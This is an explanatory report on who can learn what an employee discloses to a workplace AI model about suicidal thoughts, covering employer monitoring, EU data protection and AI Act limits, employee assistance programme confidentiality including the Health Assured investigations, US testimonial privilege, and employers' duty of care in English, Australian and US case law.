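OpenAI advises people to use a personal account for anything unrelated to work. This is good advice if the account uses a personal email address. ConductAtlas quotes a passage from OpenAI's privacy policy under which OpenAI may tell an employer about an account that someone opened with a work email address. If the employer later claims that email domain, its administrators may gain access to the data in the account.

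A work laptop can also expose what employees tell an AI. According to Microsoft, Purview can detect visits to AI websites and sensitive information that employees paste into them. To capture the full text, the employer has to set up the browser or connect a network security service, and then choose to record content, which the standard policies for outside AI sites do not do. Other companies' products may capture more. Viktor Bulanek, the founder of a security testing company, warned in Founder Reports' *Workers Are Skipping Their Company's Mental Health Benefits and Talking to AI* that certificates on work devices typically let security software read whatever those devices send. Dana would avoid most of these risks by using her own phone off the company's network.

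### European limits

European law restricts how an employer may use this access, even if the software allows more. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a statement that someone is thinking of suicide is health data, which organisations may process only if one of a short list of exceptions applies.

One exception is explicit consent, but employers can seldom rely on it. Consent must be freely given, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, considers it unlikely that employees can refuse their employer without fearing the consequences. Consent can still be valid if refusing has no adverse consequences for the employee, but ticking a box to use an assistant that everyone needs for their job is probably not valid consent.

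The other exceptions are narrower. An employer may process health data where employment law requires it, or to defend a legal claim. Occupational doctors may process it under a duty of secrecy. Health data may also be processed to protect someone's life, but only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. That would cover an employee found unconscious at her desk, but would be a poor basis for scanning everyone's chats in case somebody is suicidal.

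An employer that turns on a self-harm classifier is deliberately looking for health data, so its position would probably be harder to defend than that of an employer whose general assistant happens to receive Dana's message. This is a problem for well-meaning European employers, because the scanning most likely to find a suicidal employee is also among the hardest to justify legally.

Employers also have to tell staff about monitoring. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had read an engineer's messages on a work account, including intimate ones to his fiancée and brother, and then dismissed him. The company had banned personal use of its computers, but the European Court of Human Rights still found a violation of his right to privacy, because the Romanian courts had not properly checked whether he knew in advance how far the monitoring would go, or whether the employer could have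 used a less intrusive method. National law can add limits. In Germany, a works council, which represents employees within a company, has a say over technology that can monitor staff.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission reads these exceptions narrowly and considers systems for detecting burnout or depression at work still illegal.

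But the ban applies only to systems that use biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or typing rhythm. The Commission does not count the content of written text as biometric. An employer therefore may not use a camera to guess from Dana's face that she is miserable, but the ban does not stop it from using software to find a message in which she says she wants to die. If she uses a voice assistant, the ban would cover analysis of her tone but not of a transcript. For typed messages, employees in the EU have to rely mainly on the GDPR and national employment law.

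### What workers know about access

Many employees seem to confide in chatbots about work, although much of the evidence comes from businesses with a commercial interest in the subject. Founder Reports, a business website that earns money from affiliate advertising, surveyed 2,000 US workers in July 2026. It found that 42.6% had talked to a chatbot about work stress, but only 10.7% had ever used their employer's mental health support. When asked whom they could be completely honest with if work was harming them, 20.9% chose a chatbot, 17.2% their manager and 4.5% HR.

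The people under most strain trusted their managers least. Among those whose work affected their wellbeing every day, 28.9% could be completely honest with a chatbot and 12.3% with their manager. Among those whose work never affected their wellbeing, 9.2% could be completely honest with a chatbot and 26.6% with their manager. Bad managers may explain both the strain and the distrust. If so, many of the people confiding in chatbots have the same reason as Dana not to involve their employer.

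Use was also high in a George Mason University survey of 507 US adults in December 2025, which was not limited to workers. Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* reports that 53.6% used chatbots for stress, anxiety or other mental health needs. The figure in the KFF poll, which asked about mental health information, was 16%, so the wording of the question probably makes a large difference.

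Much less is known about whether workers realise who can read their chats. EisnerAmper, an accounting and advisory firm, surveyed US desk workers with degrees who used AI for work (Security Magazine, 2025). Only 22% said their employer actively monitored their AI use, and 60% relied on free AI platforms, which suggests that many were not using accounts managed by their employer. But an employer that doesn't monitor chats now may still be able to read old ones later, during a dispute. Bulanek believes that most employees are unaware of this, though he gave no figures.

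## Confidentiality in employee assistance programmes

Suppose Dana's assistant sends her to her company's EAP instead of HR. Talking to the EAP usually isn't the same as telling HR, but what her employer learns depends heavily on whether she goes to the EAP herself or her manager sends her.

### How an EAP works and who pays

EAPs began in the 1970s as workplace programmes for alcohol and drug problems. They now deal with almost any personal difficulty, including debt, divorce and depression. The field's main professional body is the Employee Assistance Professionals Association (EAPA). Its standards (EAPA, 2010) give an EAP two purposes: to help organisations with productivity, and to help employees with personal problems that may affect their work.

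An employee normally starts by phoning a helpline. A counsellor asks what is wrong and how much danger she is in, then helps on the spot, arranges a few sessions or refers her elsewhere. The US Office of Personnel Management's *Federal Employee Assistance Programs, Guiding Principles, Framework and Definitions* (2008) puts short-term counselling at about one to six sessions. Someone who needs more has to move to another counsellor, often through health insurance or at her own expense.

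The EAP's own sessions are free to the employee. Employers commonly pay an outside provider a flat annual fee for each person on the payroll, so, as OPM points out, the provider earns the same whether one employee uses the service all year or hundreds do. Each extra session therefore costs the provider money, though low use may count against it when the employer decides whether to renew the contract.

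Some large companies run internal programmes with their own counsellors. Most other programmes are external, run by a specialist firm that one company hires or several small employers share. Some unions also run programmes for their members. An internal counsellor knows how the company works, but Dana might meet her in the canteen, and the same employer pays them both. An external counsellor is more distant and may be a local therapist subcontracted by the provider. The provider still wants the employer to renew its contract, so both arrangements involve dual loyalty.

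EAPA wants every EAP to be separate from HR, but also expects it to work with HR, legal and security, and to coach managers on how to approach "troubled employees". Dana's manager could phone the same service for advice on handling her, and the EAP might hear his version of events before hers. Counsellors are supposed to share what they hear in such consultations only with people who need to know it. When an employee's interests conflict with the organisation's, OPM advises federal EAPs to help the two sides compromise, but Dana may want someone who is on her side.

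### What counsellors promise

EAPA requires each programme to have a written policy on confidentiality and its limits. A client who comes in person signs a statement describing those limits. On the phone, the counsellor explains them and notes this in the client's record.

The EAP must keep client records out of personnel files and store them under lock or on a protected computer system, where only EAP staff can open them. The employer gets statistics about the whole workforce, and the EAP leaves out any category that might identify someone. If only one person in Dana's office called about a conflict with a manager last quarter, the EAP should leave that category out of its report to her employer.

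EAPA's code of ethics forbids members to disclose information without the client's consent, unless silence would probably lead to an "imminent threat of serious bodily harm to the client or others". Dana has mentioned no plan, so a counsellor would probably have no grounds yet to override her wishes. But the counsellor would ask about plans and means, and Dana's answers could provide those grounds within minutes.

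The standards recognise other limits too, including court orders, laws that require counsellors to report certain dangers, and the employer's own policies, which give employers some influence over the exceptions. The British provider Care first, for example, makes an exception when a caller's actions "pose a threat to the security of your organisation", although the counsellor first discusses with the caller what to do. Dana's message poses no such threat, but an employee who had copied confidential emails to prove that her manager was bullying her might have more reason to worry.

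Providers also differ in how they handle suicidal thoughts. Health Assured, a large British provider, says in its employee guide, *Calling the EAP Helpline*, that suicidal thoughts are one reason its counsellors might contact a caller's GP. This is a lower threshold than imminent harm. The counsellors ask for consent first, but may go ahead without it if someone is in immediate danger. They would contact a GP or the emergency services, who have no say over the caller's job.

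### What the employer learns

If Dana phones the EAP herself (self-referral), her employer should learn nothing about her. Health Assured tells callers that it will not contact their employer or occupational health team. Under its *Privacy Policy*, Health Assured, not the employer, controls the counselling records, so an HR officer can't get a copy just by asking. Health Assured's app is slightly less private. Employers can see users' registration details, to check that they are eligible, but not what they do in the app. Signing up reveals little, because the app also counts steps and tracks sleep.

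#### When a manager makes the referral

Managers can refer an employee formally, usually because her work has got worse. EAPA calls the usual method "constructive confrontation", in which the manager presents evidence of the problem and offers the EAP as help. The manager can then learn whether the employee attended counselling, but not what she said there. At Washington State University, according to its *EAP Confidentiality*, a supervisor who asks can find out whether the employee contacted the EAP and on which dates she attended. The EAP releases nothing else without her consent, unless the law requires it or someone's safety is at stake.

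Health Assured accepts a referral only with the employee's written consent. It then emails the employer to acknowledge the referral form, and emails again if it can't reach the employee. An employee who consents and then avoids the calls may therefore look uncooperative to the employer.

This route would be bad for Dana because the manager she is complaining about could be the one receiving updates. EAPA expects the EAP to keep talking to whoever made the referral, within the limits of confidentiality, for example by asking the supervisor about the employee's performance six months later. It also requires the EAP to state in advance what managers will learn. Dana could ask to see that policy before agreeing to anything.

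An employee's consent means less if her job depends on it. Thomson Reuters' *Can our company require a third party EAP vendor to provide us* answers a question from an American employer that requires staff to complete counselling after a positive drug test. The employer may demand proof of completion as a condition of employment, but the EAP should not supply it until the employee signs an authorisation. If she refuses to sign, the employer may dismiss her under its policy.

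#### When the employer orders an assessment

A fitness-for-duty assessment is not confidential in the ordinary sense, because the examiner reports to the employer. An employer that doubts whether someone can do her job safely asks a doctor or psychologist to examine her. Even an examiner who keeps the diagnosis private has to answer the employer's question. US disability law allows employers to require such an examination only when it is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

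EAPA tries to keep its counsellors from evaluating employees for their employers. If an employer asks the EAP whether an employee's condition counts as a disability, the counsellor should suggest asking the employee or arranging an independent evaluation, even if the employee has agreed to let the EAP answer. A similar problem arises in transport, where federal rules send workers who fail a drug test to a "substance abuse professional" who reports to the employer. EAPA advises EAPs to consider whether taking on that role would make employees stop seeing the EAP as a safe place to get help.

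Employees may not notice whether they are dealing with EAP counselling or occupational health, because one company can sell both. Health Assured does. Dana could phone its EAP helpline on Monday and have an occupational health assessment with the same company, booked by her employer, on Friday. It would help her to ask before each conversation who will get a report.

### How US law protects EAP conversations

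American employees have several legal protections, but none covers every EAP. Thomson Reuters explains that HIPAA applies to EAPs that provide counselling, because the law treats them as health plans. HIPAA does not directly bind the employer. *Workplace Wellness*, guidance from the US health department, distinguishes wellness programmes that are part of a group health plan, whose records HIPAA protects, from those an employer offers directly, whose records it does not. By the same logic, an EAP that only gives out phone numbers may well fall outside HIPAA. State law and counsellors' licensing rules may still protect the client.

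Stricter federal rules, known as 42 CFR Part 2, protect records of treatment for drug and alcohol problems. They are meant to let people get treatment without fearing that someone will use the records against them, for example in a prosecution. The rules cover only programmes with federal assistance. In 2010, EAPA told its members that EAPs without direct federal funding were exempt, but the regulations define assistance more broadly, and tax-exempt status can be enough. The government amended the rules in 2024 to bring them closer to HIPAA. The rules would matter to Dana only if she mentioned drinking or drugs, most likely if the EAP then referred her to a specialist clinic.

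#### Jaffee and Oleszko

The strongest protection against disclosure in court is testimonial privilege, a right to keep certain conversations out of evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court case behind the rule for therapists, *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), involved workplace counselling. Mary Lu Redmond, a police officer in an Illinois village, shot and killed Ricky Allen in 1991. She then had about 50 sessions with Karen Beyer, a licensed clinical social worker whom the village also employed. Allen's family sued Redmond and the village, and wanted Beyer's notes.

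The trial judge ordered Redmond and Beyer to hand over the notes, but they refused. He told the jury that it could presume the notes would have hurt Redmond's case, and the jury awarded the family $545,000. An appeals court ordered a new trial and recognised a privilege, but would have let judges set it aside when the need for evidence outweighed the patient's privacy. The Supreme Court agreed that the notes were privileged but rejected the balancing test because patients could not know in advance whether a judge would keep their conversations private. It also thought that courts would lose little evidence, since without a privilege many patients would never say the things that courts wanted as evidence.

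Beyer was licensed, but many EAP counsellors are not. The Ninth Circuit's *Oleszko v. State Compensation Insurance Fund* (2001) extended the privilege to them. Oksana Oleszko had sued her employer for sexual harassment, discrimination and retaliation. She asked for the EAP's records of conversations with other employees, hoping to show a pattern, and the EAP refused. It had a coordinator and three consultants, none of them a licensed psychologist, psychiatrist or social worker, and it kept its files in a locked cabinet. The court upheld the refusal. It reasoned that EAP staff often refer employees to therapists and hear much the same private information, so a privilege limited to therapists would leave those earlier conversations unprotected.

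The ruling protected Oleszko's colleagues, but it also deprived her of possible evidence against the employer. If five other people had told Dana's EAP about the same manager, she probably could not use their records either. In both *Jaffee* and *Oleszko*, the employer wanted the counselling records to stay secret, and EAPA filed a brief supporting the employer in *Oleszko*. The cases establish an important right for employees, but they are poor evidence of how hard an EAP would resist an employer that wanted the records opened.

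Dana could also lose the protection in several ways. The Ninth Circuit's rulings bind federal courts only in the western United States. If she brings only state claims, state law decides what is privileged, and the State Bar of Arizona has published a warning that employees there may be unable to keep conversations with unlicensed EAP counsellors out of court. Advocate Magazine's *Degrees of privacy in federal court* explains that lawyers also often dispute the privilege when an employee seeks damages for emotional distress, which Dana might well do.

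### When a chatbot answers first

EAP providers have begun offering software for users to consult before they speak to a counsellor. Health Assured's *What is Wisdom AI?* describes a search tool built from its team's answers to thousands of common questions, and suggests it as a "first port of call" for anyone with a wellbeing question. The sample questions are mild and cover anxiety, sleep and imposter syndrome. The company, which now trades as Wisdom Wellbeing, says users who need more can phone its counsellors at any hour. This is signposting, meaning that users have to make the call themselves.

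Wysa, a chatbot that companies buy for their staff, handles more of the conversation itself. Make Difference Media's *Wysa*, a profile on a workplace wellbeing site, describes the chatbot as an anonymous "digital front door" that helps employees manage stress and find the right service among their employer's benefits, and that also gives HR teams "insights" for planning.

A chatbot makes it harder to explain the limits of confidentiality before a user discloses something private. A counsellor can interrupt a caller to explain them, but someone typing to a chatbot may disclose everything before reading the terms. Providers could partly solve this by stating the limits in two plain sentences on the first screen.

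Anonymity is a harder problem. Health Assured's phone counsellors ask for a caller's name, address, phone number and date of birth so they can send help if she is in immediate danger. A chatbot can't send help to an anonymous user. Some people will tell it more for that reason, and anonymity may be better for Dana tonight, since she has mentioned no plan. But if she had already taken an overdose, she could die because the chatbot couldn't send anyone.

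EAPA requires EAPs to offer crisis help from qualified professionals at all hours. One of its examples is an online system that staff monitor around the clock, with a professional on call. A chatbot that only displays a phone number provides less than this, but the provider may still meet the requirement through its helpline.

It is also unclear whether the privilege from *Oleszko* would cover a chatbot. The Ninth Circuit stressed that the EAP's staff had training and presented themselves as counsellors. It distinguished them from volunteers answering phones for Alcoholics Anonymous, whose conversations another court had refused to protect. Like those volunteers, a chatbot has no counsellor training that a court would recognise. But the Ninth Circuit also wanted to protect what people reveal in order to reach a therapist, and employees answer a chatbot's intake questions for that same purpose.

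AI can also be involved after a human has answered. Health Assured's privacy policy says the company may use AI to transcribe or summarise calls, but only with the caller's explicit consent, and callers who refuse get the same service. The company rules out automated decisions about care. If a caller agrees, the AI could produce a much fuller record than a counsellor's notes.

### The Health Assured case

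Health Assured describes itself as the largest EAP provider in the UK and Ireland. It belongs to the Peninsula Group, whose other businesses advise employers on HR and employment law. In March 2024, the BBC radio programme *File on 4* reported complaints about its helpline. One man who called with suicidal thoughts said the counsellor had advised him to go on a date with his wife. It was his third call, and the counsellor did not refer him for structured counselling, according to Briah's *Health Assured faces investigation into counselling service*. The BBC also heard that the company urged counsellors to keep calls short and limit referrals to therapists, according to HR Magazine's *Major EAP provider accused of failings*. Health Assured rejected the allegations.

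In a second report, on 12 July 2024, the BBC alleged that Health Assured had let corporate clients listen to helpline calls without the callers' knowledge or permission. Former counsellors at the company called this unethical, and lawyers told the BBC that it risked breaking privacy and data protection law. The BBC also alleged that job candidates had listened to live calls on recruitment days, and that at busy times calls went to staff at other Peninsula companies.

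Health Assured's chief executive, Bertrand Stern-Gillet, called the report "categorically untrue and unfair". According to *Health Assured denies report it breached confidentiality of callers* (Browne, 2024), the company said the candidates were qualified counsellors who had agreed to strict confidentiality and observed calls only briefly, without any information that could identify the caller. It said calls could have reached other Peninsula companies only if someone dialled the wrong number. The company thus accepted that outsiders had listened to some calls but disputed that this was eavesdropping. Its quoted reply did not similarly explain what corporate clients had or hadn't heard.

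Three bodies looked into the matter. The British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy (BACP), which accredited the company's counselling service but not the whole EAP, had been investigating since March and suspended the accreditation later in 2024. That September, in reply to a customer's freedom of information request, the UK's data protection regulator confirmed that it had made enquiries with the company (ICO, 2024). The third body was UK EAPA, the British branch of the EAP industry's association.

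UK EAPA called confidentiality the "central tenet" of an EAP and warned that members who broke its standards could lose their membership, according to Health & Protection's *EAPA ‘extremely saddened’ as it probes Health Assured over confidentiality concerns*. After the BACP suspension, UK EAPA said it hoped to give an outcome of its Health Assured investigation "within the coming days". It gave the outcome at its annual general meeting in March 2026, according to Roberts (2026) in *EAPA publishes results of Health Assured investigation*.

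UK EAPA's published finding, *BBC File on 4 Allegations*, is a few paragraphs long and does not name the company. The board concluded that "a few aspects" of the actions described fell short of its ethical standards, particularly on confidentiality and informed consent. It asked for another independent audit, expected to take no further action, and thanked the provider for its cooperation. Health Assured did not dispute the conclusions and was "delighted" that the review was over, according to Health & Protection's *EAPA finds Health Assured did not meet expected ethical standards*. The company's web page *Our Accreditations* again lists BACP accreditation.

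The finding supports part of the BBC's account, but it is too vague to show which part. It does not establish how many calls other people heard, whether those listeners included corporate clients, or whether anyone told the callers. The breaches may have been minor. A former caller cannot tell from the finding whether a stranger heard her.

UK EAPA also had a conflict of interest. Under its bylaws (UK EAPA, 2022), it exists both to promote the EAP profession and to maintain a code of ethics for its members, who get most of their income from employers. UK EAPA's *Executive Committee & Structure* lists a board drawn largely from provider companies, with Stern-Gillet as its elected treasurer. The list is undated, so he may not have been treasurer during the review, and he may have stepped aside if he was. Even without him, the board consisted of competitors and colleagues who shared an interest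 in employers continuing to trust EAPs.

That interest could encourage either strict or lenient discipline. An industry that depends on trust has a reason to expel a member who damages that trust, and UK EAPA did publish a finding against a very large provider. But the industry also has a reason to settle a scandal quietly. The long delay and mild outcome fit that explanation, but they fit a careful inquiry into small failings equally well. BACP, which represents counsellors, suspended the provider's accreditation within months.

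A deeper problem is that callers, employers and auditors were all poorly placed to notice. Callers can't tell who else is on the line. Employers choose the provider but see only statistics, and if the BBC was right, some of them were listening in themselves. UK EAPA's audits require satisfactory answers about confidentiality, but checking a provider's answers is different from checking who is listening to a particular call. Former staff and journalists made the matter public. The company's current privacy policy at least warns that staff may record calls or monitor them live for training and quality, with explicit consent for recording sensitive information.

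None of this makes HR a better choice for Dana. An HR officer who reads her message has far more power to harm her than a stranger who overhears an unnamed caller. But she can't easily check whether the confidentiality promised on an EAP poster is enforced.

### Who uses EAPs and who stays away

Good current figures on EAP use are scarce. Industry estimates usually put it at a single-digit percentage of eligible employees each year. The 10.7% in the Founder Reports survey counts anyone who has ever used an employer's mental health support, a wider category than EAPs. Rates are also hard to compare because programmes define use differently. In an example from OPM, a programme's counselling cases equal 6% of employees and its simple requests for information equal another 4%. That programme could advertise a rate of 10%, but most of the difference between it and a programme reporting 6% would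 come from what each one counts.

Demand seems to be growing. Health Assured received just under 277,000 contacts in 2019 and more than 475,000 in 2023, Stern-Gillet said in Make Difference Media's *Those negative news stories*. Some of the rise may come from new corporate clients or repeat callers. He estimated that only a few callers a week are at high risk of suicide; the 2023 total works out to roughly 9,000 contacts a week. He also said that EAPs were not set up for people in crisis, although the industry's own standards require crisis cover at all hours. That is a reason for an assistant to give Dana a crisis line as well as the EAP's number.

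Doubt about confidentiality is one of several reasons employees avoid EAPs, though there is little good evidence on which reasons matter most. The Ninth Circuit cited two studies in which many employees considered confidentiality an important condition of using an EAP, but those date from 1988 and 1997. The counsellors in India encountered the same doubt more recently.

Many employees may forget that the service exists. Stern-Gillet complained that employers promote an EAP when they buy it and then stop, and urged them to keep mentioning it. He has a commercial interest in happy clients, but his company charges a flat fee and gains little from extra calls, so his advice is more credible than most marketing. He would like people to call before they reach a crisis, which would also cost the provider less.

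Money limits the service in other ways. An industry colleague told Stern-Gillet that EAPs now provide more than they once did for a fifth of the price. He conceded that the standard six sessions are too few for some people, and that stopping there with serious problems unresolved could be dangerous. An employee who expects to lose her counsellor after six sessions may decide not to start counselling.

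Stern-Gillet also thinks that a phone call is a high barrier for someone vulnerable, and suggests live chat with a human as an alternative. Dana has already shown that she finds typing easier. If she calls a helpline like Health Assured's for the first time, the person who answers will ask for her employer's name. The counsellor needs it to set her up on the system, but someone who is afraid of her employer finding out might want to hang up when she hears the question. The assistant could warn her about it before she dials.

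## The duty of care once an employer knows

If HR reads Dana's message, the company may have to act on it. Employers owe their staff a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm to them. What an employer can foresee depends largely on what it knows. If Dana phones the EAP herself, her employer learns nothing about her, so its legal position barely changes.

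### Negligence in four steps

An employee who sues her employer for negligence usually has to prove four things:

1. Duty: the employer owed her a duty of care. Courts normally take this for granted.
2. Foreseeability: a reasonable employer would have expected this kind of harm, given what the employer knew or should have known.
3. Breach: the employer failed to take steps that were reasonable in the circumstances.
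4. Causation: that failure caused the harm, or at least contributed materially to it.

Lawsuits over psychiatric illness often depend on whether the illness was foreseeable, because an employer can't find depression by inspecting the building, as it could a broken stair, and many people hide depression from their employer in particular. Before Dana wrote to the assistant, her employer could perhaps have said truthfully that it had no idea she was ill, but it can't say that once an HR officer has read her message.

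### The English cases

In *Sutherland v Hatton* (2002), the leading English decision on stress at work, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales discussed the earlier case of *Walker v Northumberland County Council* (1995). Mr Walker managed a council social work office with a heavy load of child abuse cases and had a breakdown. Although he had complained and asked for help, the judge found that the council could not have foreseen it. He returned to work after the council promised him extra help, but the council never provided it, and he had a second breakdown a few months later. The council was liable for the second breakdown because by then it knew that the job could cause him to have one.

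The 2002 decision usually known as *Hatton* combined four appeals. Two teachers, an administrative assistant and a factory worker had each won damages after stress at work made them too ill to continue. The Court of Appeal overturned three of the four awards and set out sixteen propositions for future cases. The Society of Radiographers' *Resource Handout for Hub Health and Safety Managing stress in the workplace* lists them in full.

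The threshold question is whether the employer could have foreseen harm to this particular employee. The harm must be an injury to her health caused by work, and stress alone is not enough. An employer may usually assume that an employee can cope with the normal pressures of the job unless it knows of a particular problem. It may take what she says at face value and does not generally have to make searching enquiries. It has to act only when the signs of harm are plain enough that any reasonable employer would realise it should do something.

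Dana's message would probably meet this test. She describes thoughts of suicide, which are much more serious than ordinary complaints about pressure, and she names a cause at work. Her employer could point out that she blamed her manager's behaviour only in part, but she would not have to prove that work was the whole cause of an illness.

The steps the employer must then take depend on the risk, the cost of reducing it and the employer's resources. The judges mentioned time off, a transfer, extra help and counselling as options, and added that an employer may consider the effect on other staff. A company with thousands of employees can probably find Dana another manager, but a firm of six may not have one.

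#### Confidential counselling as a defence

According to the eleventh proposition in *Hatton*, an employer that offers a confidential advice service, with referral to counselling or treatment, is unlikely to be in breach of its duty. The judges recognised that employees often hide their difficulties for fear of losing a job or a promotion. A confidential service lets them get help without that fear and without the employer having to pry. The judges made an exception for employers that place totally unreasonable demands on an employee when the risk to her is clear.

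This proposition gave employers a legal reason to buy an EAP and also supports sending Dana to someone outside management. Her workplace assistant would be a poor substitute for an EAP, even if it were good at counselling, because her employer may be able to read the conversation.

#### When the employer already knows

Leon Barber, one of the teachers who lost in *Hatton*, appealed to the House of Lords, then the highest court in the UK. According to *Workplace Stress and the Proactive Employer* (Patten, 2004), a doctor signed Barber off work for three weeks in 1996 with stress and depression. When he came back, he told the head teacher and her two deputies, in separate meetings, that he was not coping. Two of them were unsympathetic, and the third advised him to prioritise his work. A few weeks into the autumn term he went off sick again and never returned.

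In *Barber v Somerset County Council* (2004), the Lords ruled in Barber's favour, on the narrow ground that the trial judge had enough evidence for his decision. Lord Walker broadly accepted the guidance in *Hatton* but expected more initiative from employers. Once the school knew that an experienced teacher had been off work with depression, it should have asked what it could do for him. Some sympathy and a slightly lighter workload might have been enough. Walker thought the case was close to the borderline. Lord Scott dissented, arguing that stress was endemic in teaching and that Barber had not complained again after those meetings. Patten, a solicitor, welcomed the change of emphasis but still expected most people made ill by stress at work to get no compensation.

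*Intel v Daw* (2007) showed the limits of the counselling defence. Tracy Daw worked on payroll for Intel and had three managers who made conflicting demands. HRZone reports that she worked 50 or 60 hours a week and complained about her workload 14 times. After one manager found her in tears, she sent a long email explaining the problems and comparing her feelings to her earlier postnatal depression. Intel promised her an assistant but did not provide one, and she had a breakdown.

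Intel argued that it had met its duty by offering counselling. The Court of Appeal disagreed, and Lord Justice Pill wrote that counselling services were not "a panacea", according to Out-Law's *Intel owed depressed employee more than counselling, says Court of Appeal*. Thompsons Solicitors' *Counselling is not a cure-all* quotes his reasoning that counsellors might have made management realise it had to act, but the managers already knew that. Daw needed a lighter workload, which only management could arrange.

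The courts applied the same reasoning in a later case against the phone company O2, where an employee had warned that stress at work was making her ill and had asked for a break. Law Gazette's *Negligence* reports that O2 should have sent her to occupational health and given her the time off. Suggesting that she use its in-house counselling service was not enough, especially as she was already seeing a counsellor.

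How well an EAP protects an employer legally therefore depends on what the employer knows. If Dana's company doesn't know she is unwell, offering an EAP probably protects it. If HR has read her message and replies only with the EAP's phone number, the company probably hasn't done enough, because the EAP can't do anything about her manager.

Dana's employer could also be liable if she died. In *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008), the House of Lords held an employer responsible for the suicide of a man who had become severely depressed after an accident at work that was the employer's fault. Her family would still have to prove that the company had been negligent and that its negligence contributed to her death.

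### Two Australian cases

The High Court of Australia ruled in 2005 that an employer could assume an employee was able to do her job unless there were "evident signs" of possible psychiatric injury. *Kozarov v Victoria*, which the court decided in 2022, involved many such signs. Zagi Kozarov was a solicitor in a public prosecution unit for sexual offences, where she watched child abuse material and prepared children for cross-examination. At staff meetings she said that she dreamed of her own children as the victims in her cases and was afraid to leave them with other people.

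In April 2011 she and her colleagues signed a memo listing their symptoms of stress. She had at least 25 files, above the unit's desired maximum of 20, and her managers gave her another distressing case although she said she couldn't cope with it. During the trial she became dizzy and went on sick leave, and while away she learned that a child in the case had attempted suicide. On her first day back, her manager wrongly thought she had arrived late. She sent him long, highly emotional emails and couldn't work for the rest of the day.

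The trial judge found that by then her employer should have realised she was at risk and offered to move her to other work. Instead she stayed for several more months, and her post-traumatic stress disorder got worse. The High Court ruled for her and restored an award of A$435,000, according to Kennedys' *Lessons from Kozarov*.

Two of the judges, Kiefel and Keane, thought she had not needed to prove there had been any warning signs. Her employer's policy described psychological harm as an unavoidable result of working with trauma survivors, so in their view the employer's duty to protect her began on her first day. The English judges in *Hatton*, however, had refused to treat any occupation as inherently dangerous to mental health. Dana has an ordinary office job, so in either country she would probably need to show that her employer had some warning about her.

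*Kozarov* also shows how hard it can be to prove causation. The employer could not force her to move, so she had to show that she would have accepted an offer to move. A lower court doubted this because she was seeking promotion within the unit. The High Court found that she would have accepted, relying partly on a psychiatrist's evidence that most people follow appropriate medical advice. Dana might similarly have to show that she would have agreed to a different manager and that the change would have helped.

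In *Elisha v Vision Australia Ltd* (2024), Vision Australia had dismissed Mr Elisha after a disputed incident at a hotel on a work trip. Its managers were influenced by older allegations of aggression that they never put to him, and the trial judge called the process "a sham and a disgrace". Elisha developed major depression as a result. The High Court of Australia awarded him damages because the employer had broken a disciplinary procedure in his contract, but it left open whether employers also owe a duty of care when they discipline staff.

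An Australian employer that used Dana's message against her in an unfair dismissal might therefore have to pay for the resulting illness as well as the lost job. Since *Johnson v Unisys* (2001), however, employees in England generally can't recover damages for psychiatric harm caused by the way an employer dismissed them.

### The United States

An American in Dana's position might be unable to sue her employer for negligence. Under state workers' compensation schemes, an employee injured by her job receives medical costs and part of her lost wages without proving that anyone was at fault. In exchange, she usually can't bring such a suit, which is why lawyers call the scheme her "exclusive remedy".

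Workers' compensation schemes cover physical injuries more readily than psychiatric illness. Some states pay nothing for mental illness without a physical injury, and others require proof of unusual stress or exclude illness caused by good-faith decisions about discipline or transfers. Courts disagree about whether an employee can sue for negligence when the scheme does not cover the illness. The employee can usually still sue for discrimination.

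#### The Americans with Disabilities Act

Dana's best protection might be the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), a 1990 federal law that covers private employers with at least 15 employees. Depression often qualifies as a disability under it, though a few bad weeks might not.

If Dana is disabled under the Act and asks for help, her employer has to make reasonable accommodations unless they would cause it undue hardship. She might get time off for therapy or a later start. But the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the Act, says in its guidance on accommodation that an employer doesn't have to give an employee a new supervisor, though it may have to change how the current one manages her.

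The Act also restricts what an employer can ask. The EEOC's *Enforcement Guidance on Disability-Related Inquiries and Medical Examinations of Employees* (2000) applies the same business-necessity test to questions about a current employee's disability as to a fitness-for-duty assessment. An employer might meet that test if it had objective evidence that the employee could no longer do essential parts of her job, or that she posed a direct threat.

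A direct threat is a significant risk of substantial harm that no reasonable accommodation could reduce enough. In *Chevron v. Echazabal* (2002), the US Supreme Court allowed employers to count danger to the employee herself. The employer must assess her individually, using current medical knowledge, and consider how likely, severe and imminent the harm is and how long the risk will last. One late-night message cannot replace that assessment. In its 1997 guidance on psychiatric disabilities, the EEOC said that even an employee returning after a suicide attempt is not a direct threat in most circumstances. HR would therefore have weak grounds for removing Dana from a desk job, though it might have better grounds for examining a pilot who wrote the same thing.

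#### Why a volunteered disclosure may not be confidential

Employers must keep medical information obtained through their inquiries in separate, confidential files. They may tell supervisors about necessary restrictions or accommodations, and first aid staff about a condition that might need emergency treatment.

The Seventh Circuit's *EEOC v. Thrivent Financial for Lutherans* (2012) shows how an employee can lose this protection. Gary Messier was a temporary programmer placed at Thrivent by an agency. He missed work one day in November 2006, and his agency contact emailed to ask what was going on. Messier replied to the agency and his Thrivent supervisor with a long account of the severe migraines he had suffered since a car crash in 1984, adding that this was probably far more than they wanted to know.

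He quit a month later. Three prospective employers lost interest in him after checking his references, so he hired a company to phone his former supervisor and pose as a prospective employer. The supervisor mentioned the migraines. The EEOC sued Thrivent for revealing confidential medical information and lost. The court held that the confidentiality rule covered only information from medical examinations and inquiries, and that asking an absent worker where he was did not count as a medical inquiry.

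The EEOC had taken the opposite view in its 2000 guidance, which extended confidentiality to medical information that an employee volunteers. But guidance does not bind courts, and the Seventh Circuit's decision binds federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. If Dana worked in one of those states, her employer could argue that she volunteered everything in her message and that the ADA therefore did not require HR to keep it from her manager. State privacy law might still protect her, and her employer could not discriminate against her because of a disability.

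#### Is "How are you feeling?" a medical inquiry?

An employee might disclose much more if the assistant asks her a question first. The EEOC treats a question as disability-related if it is likely to elicit information about a disability. It does not count "How are you?" or asking someone who looks ill whether she feels all right. The Employer Handbook's *Does telling an employee to seek anger management mean that you regard* describes a federal court that relied on this guidance in siding with an employer that had suggested its EAP or anger management to an agitated employee. An assistant that asks "How are you feeling?" is therefore probably not making a medical inquiry, and an employee who answers that she wants to die may have volunteered that information.

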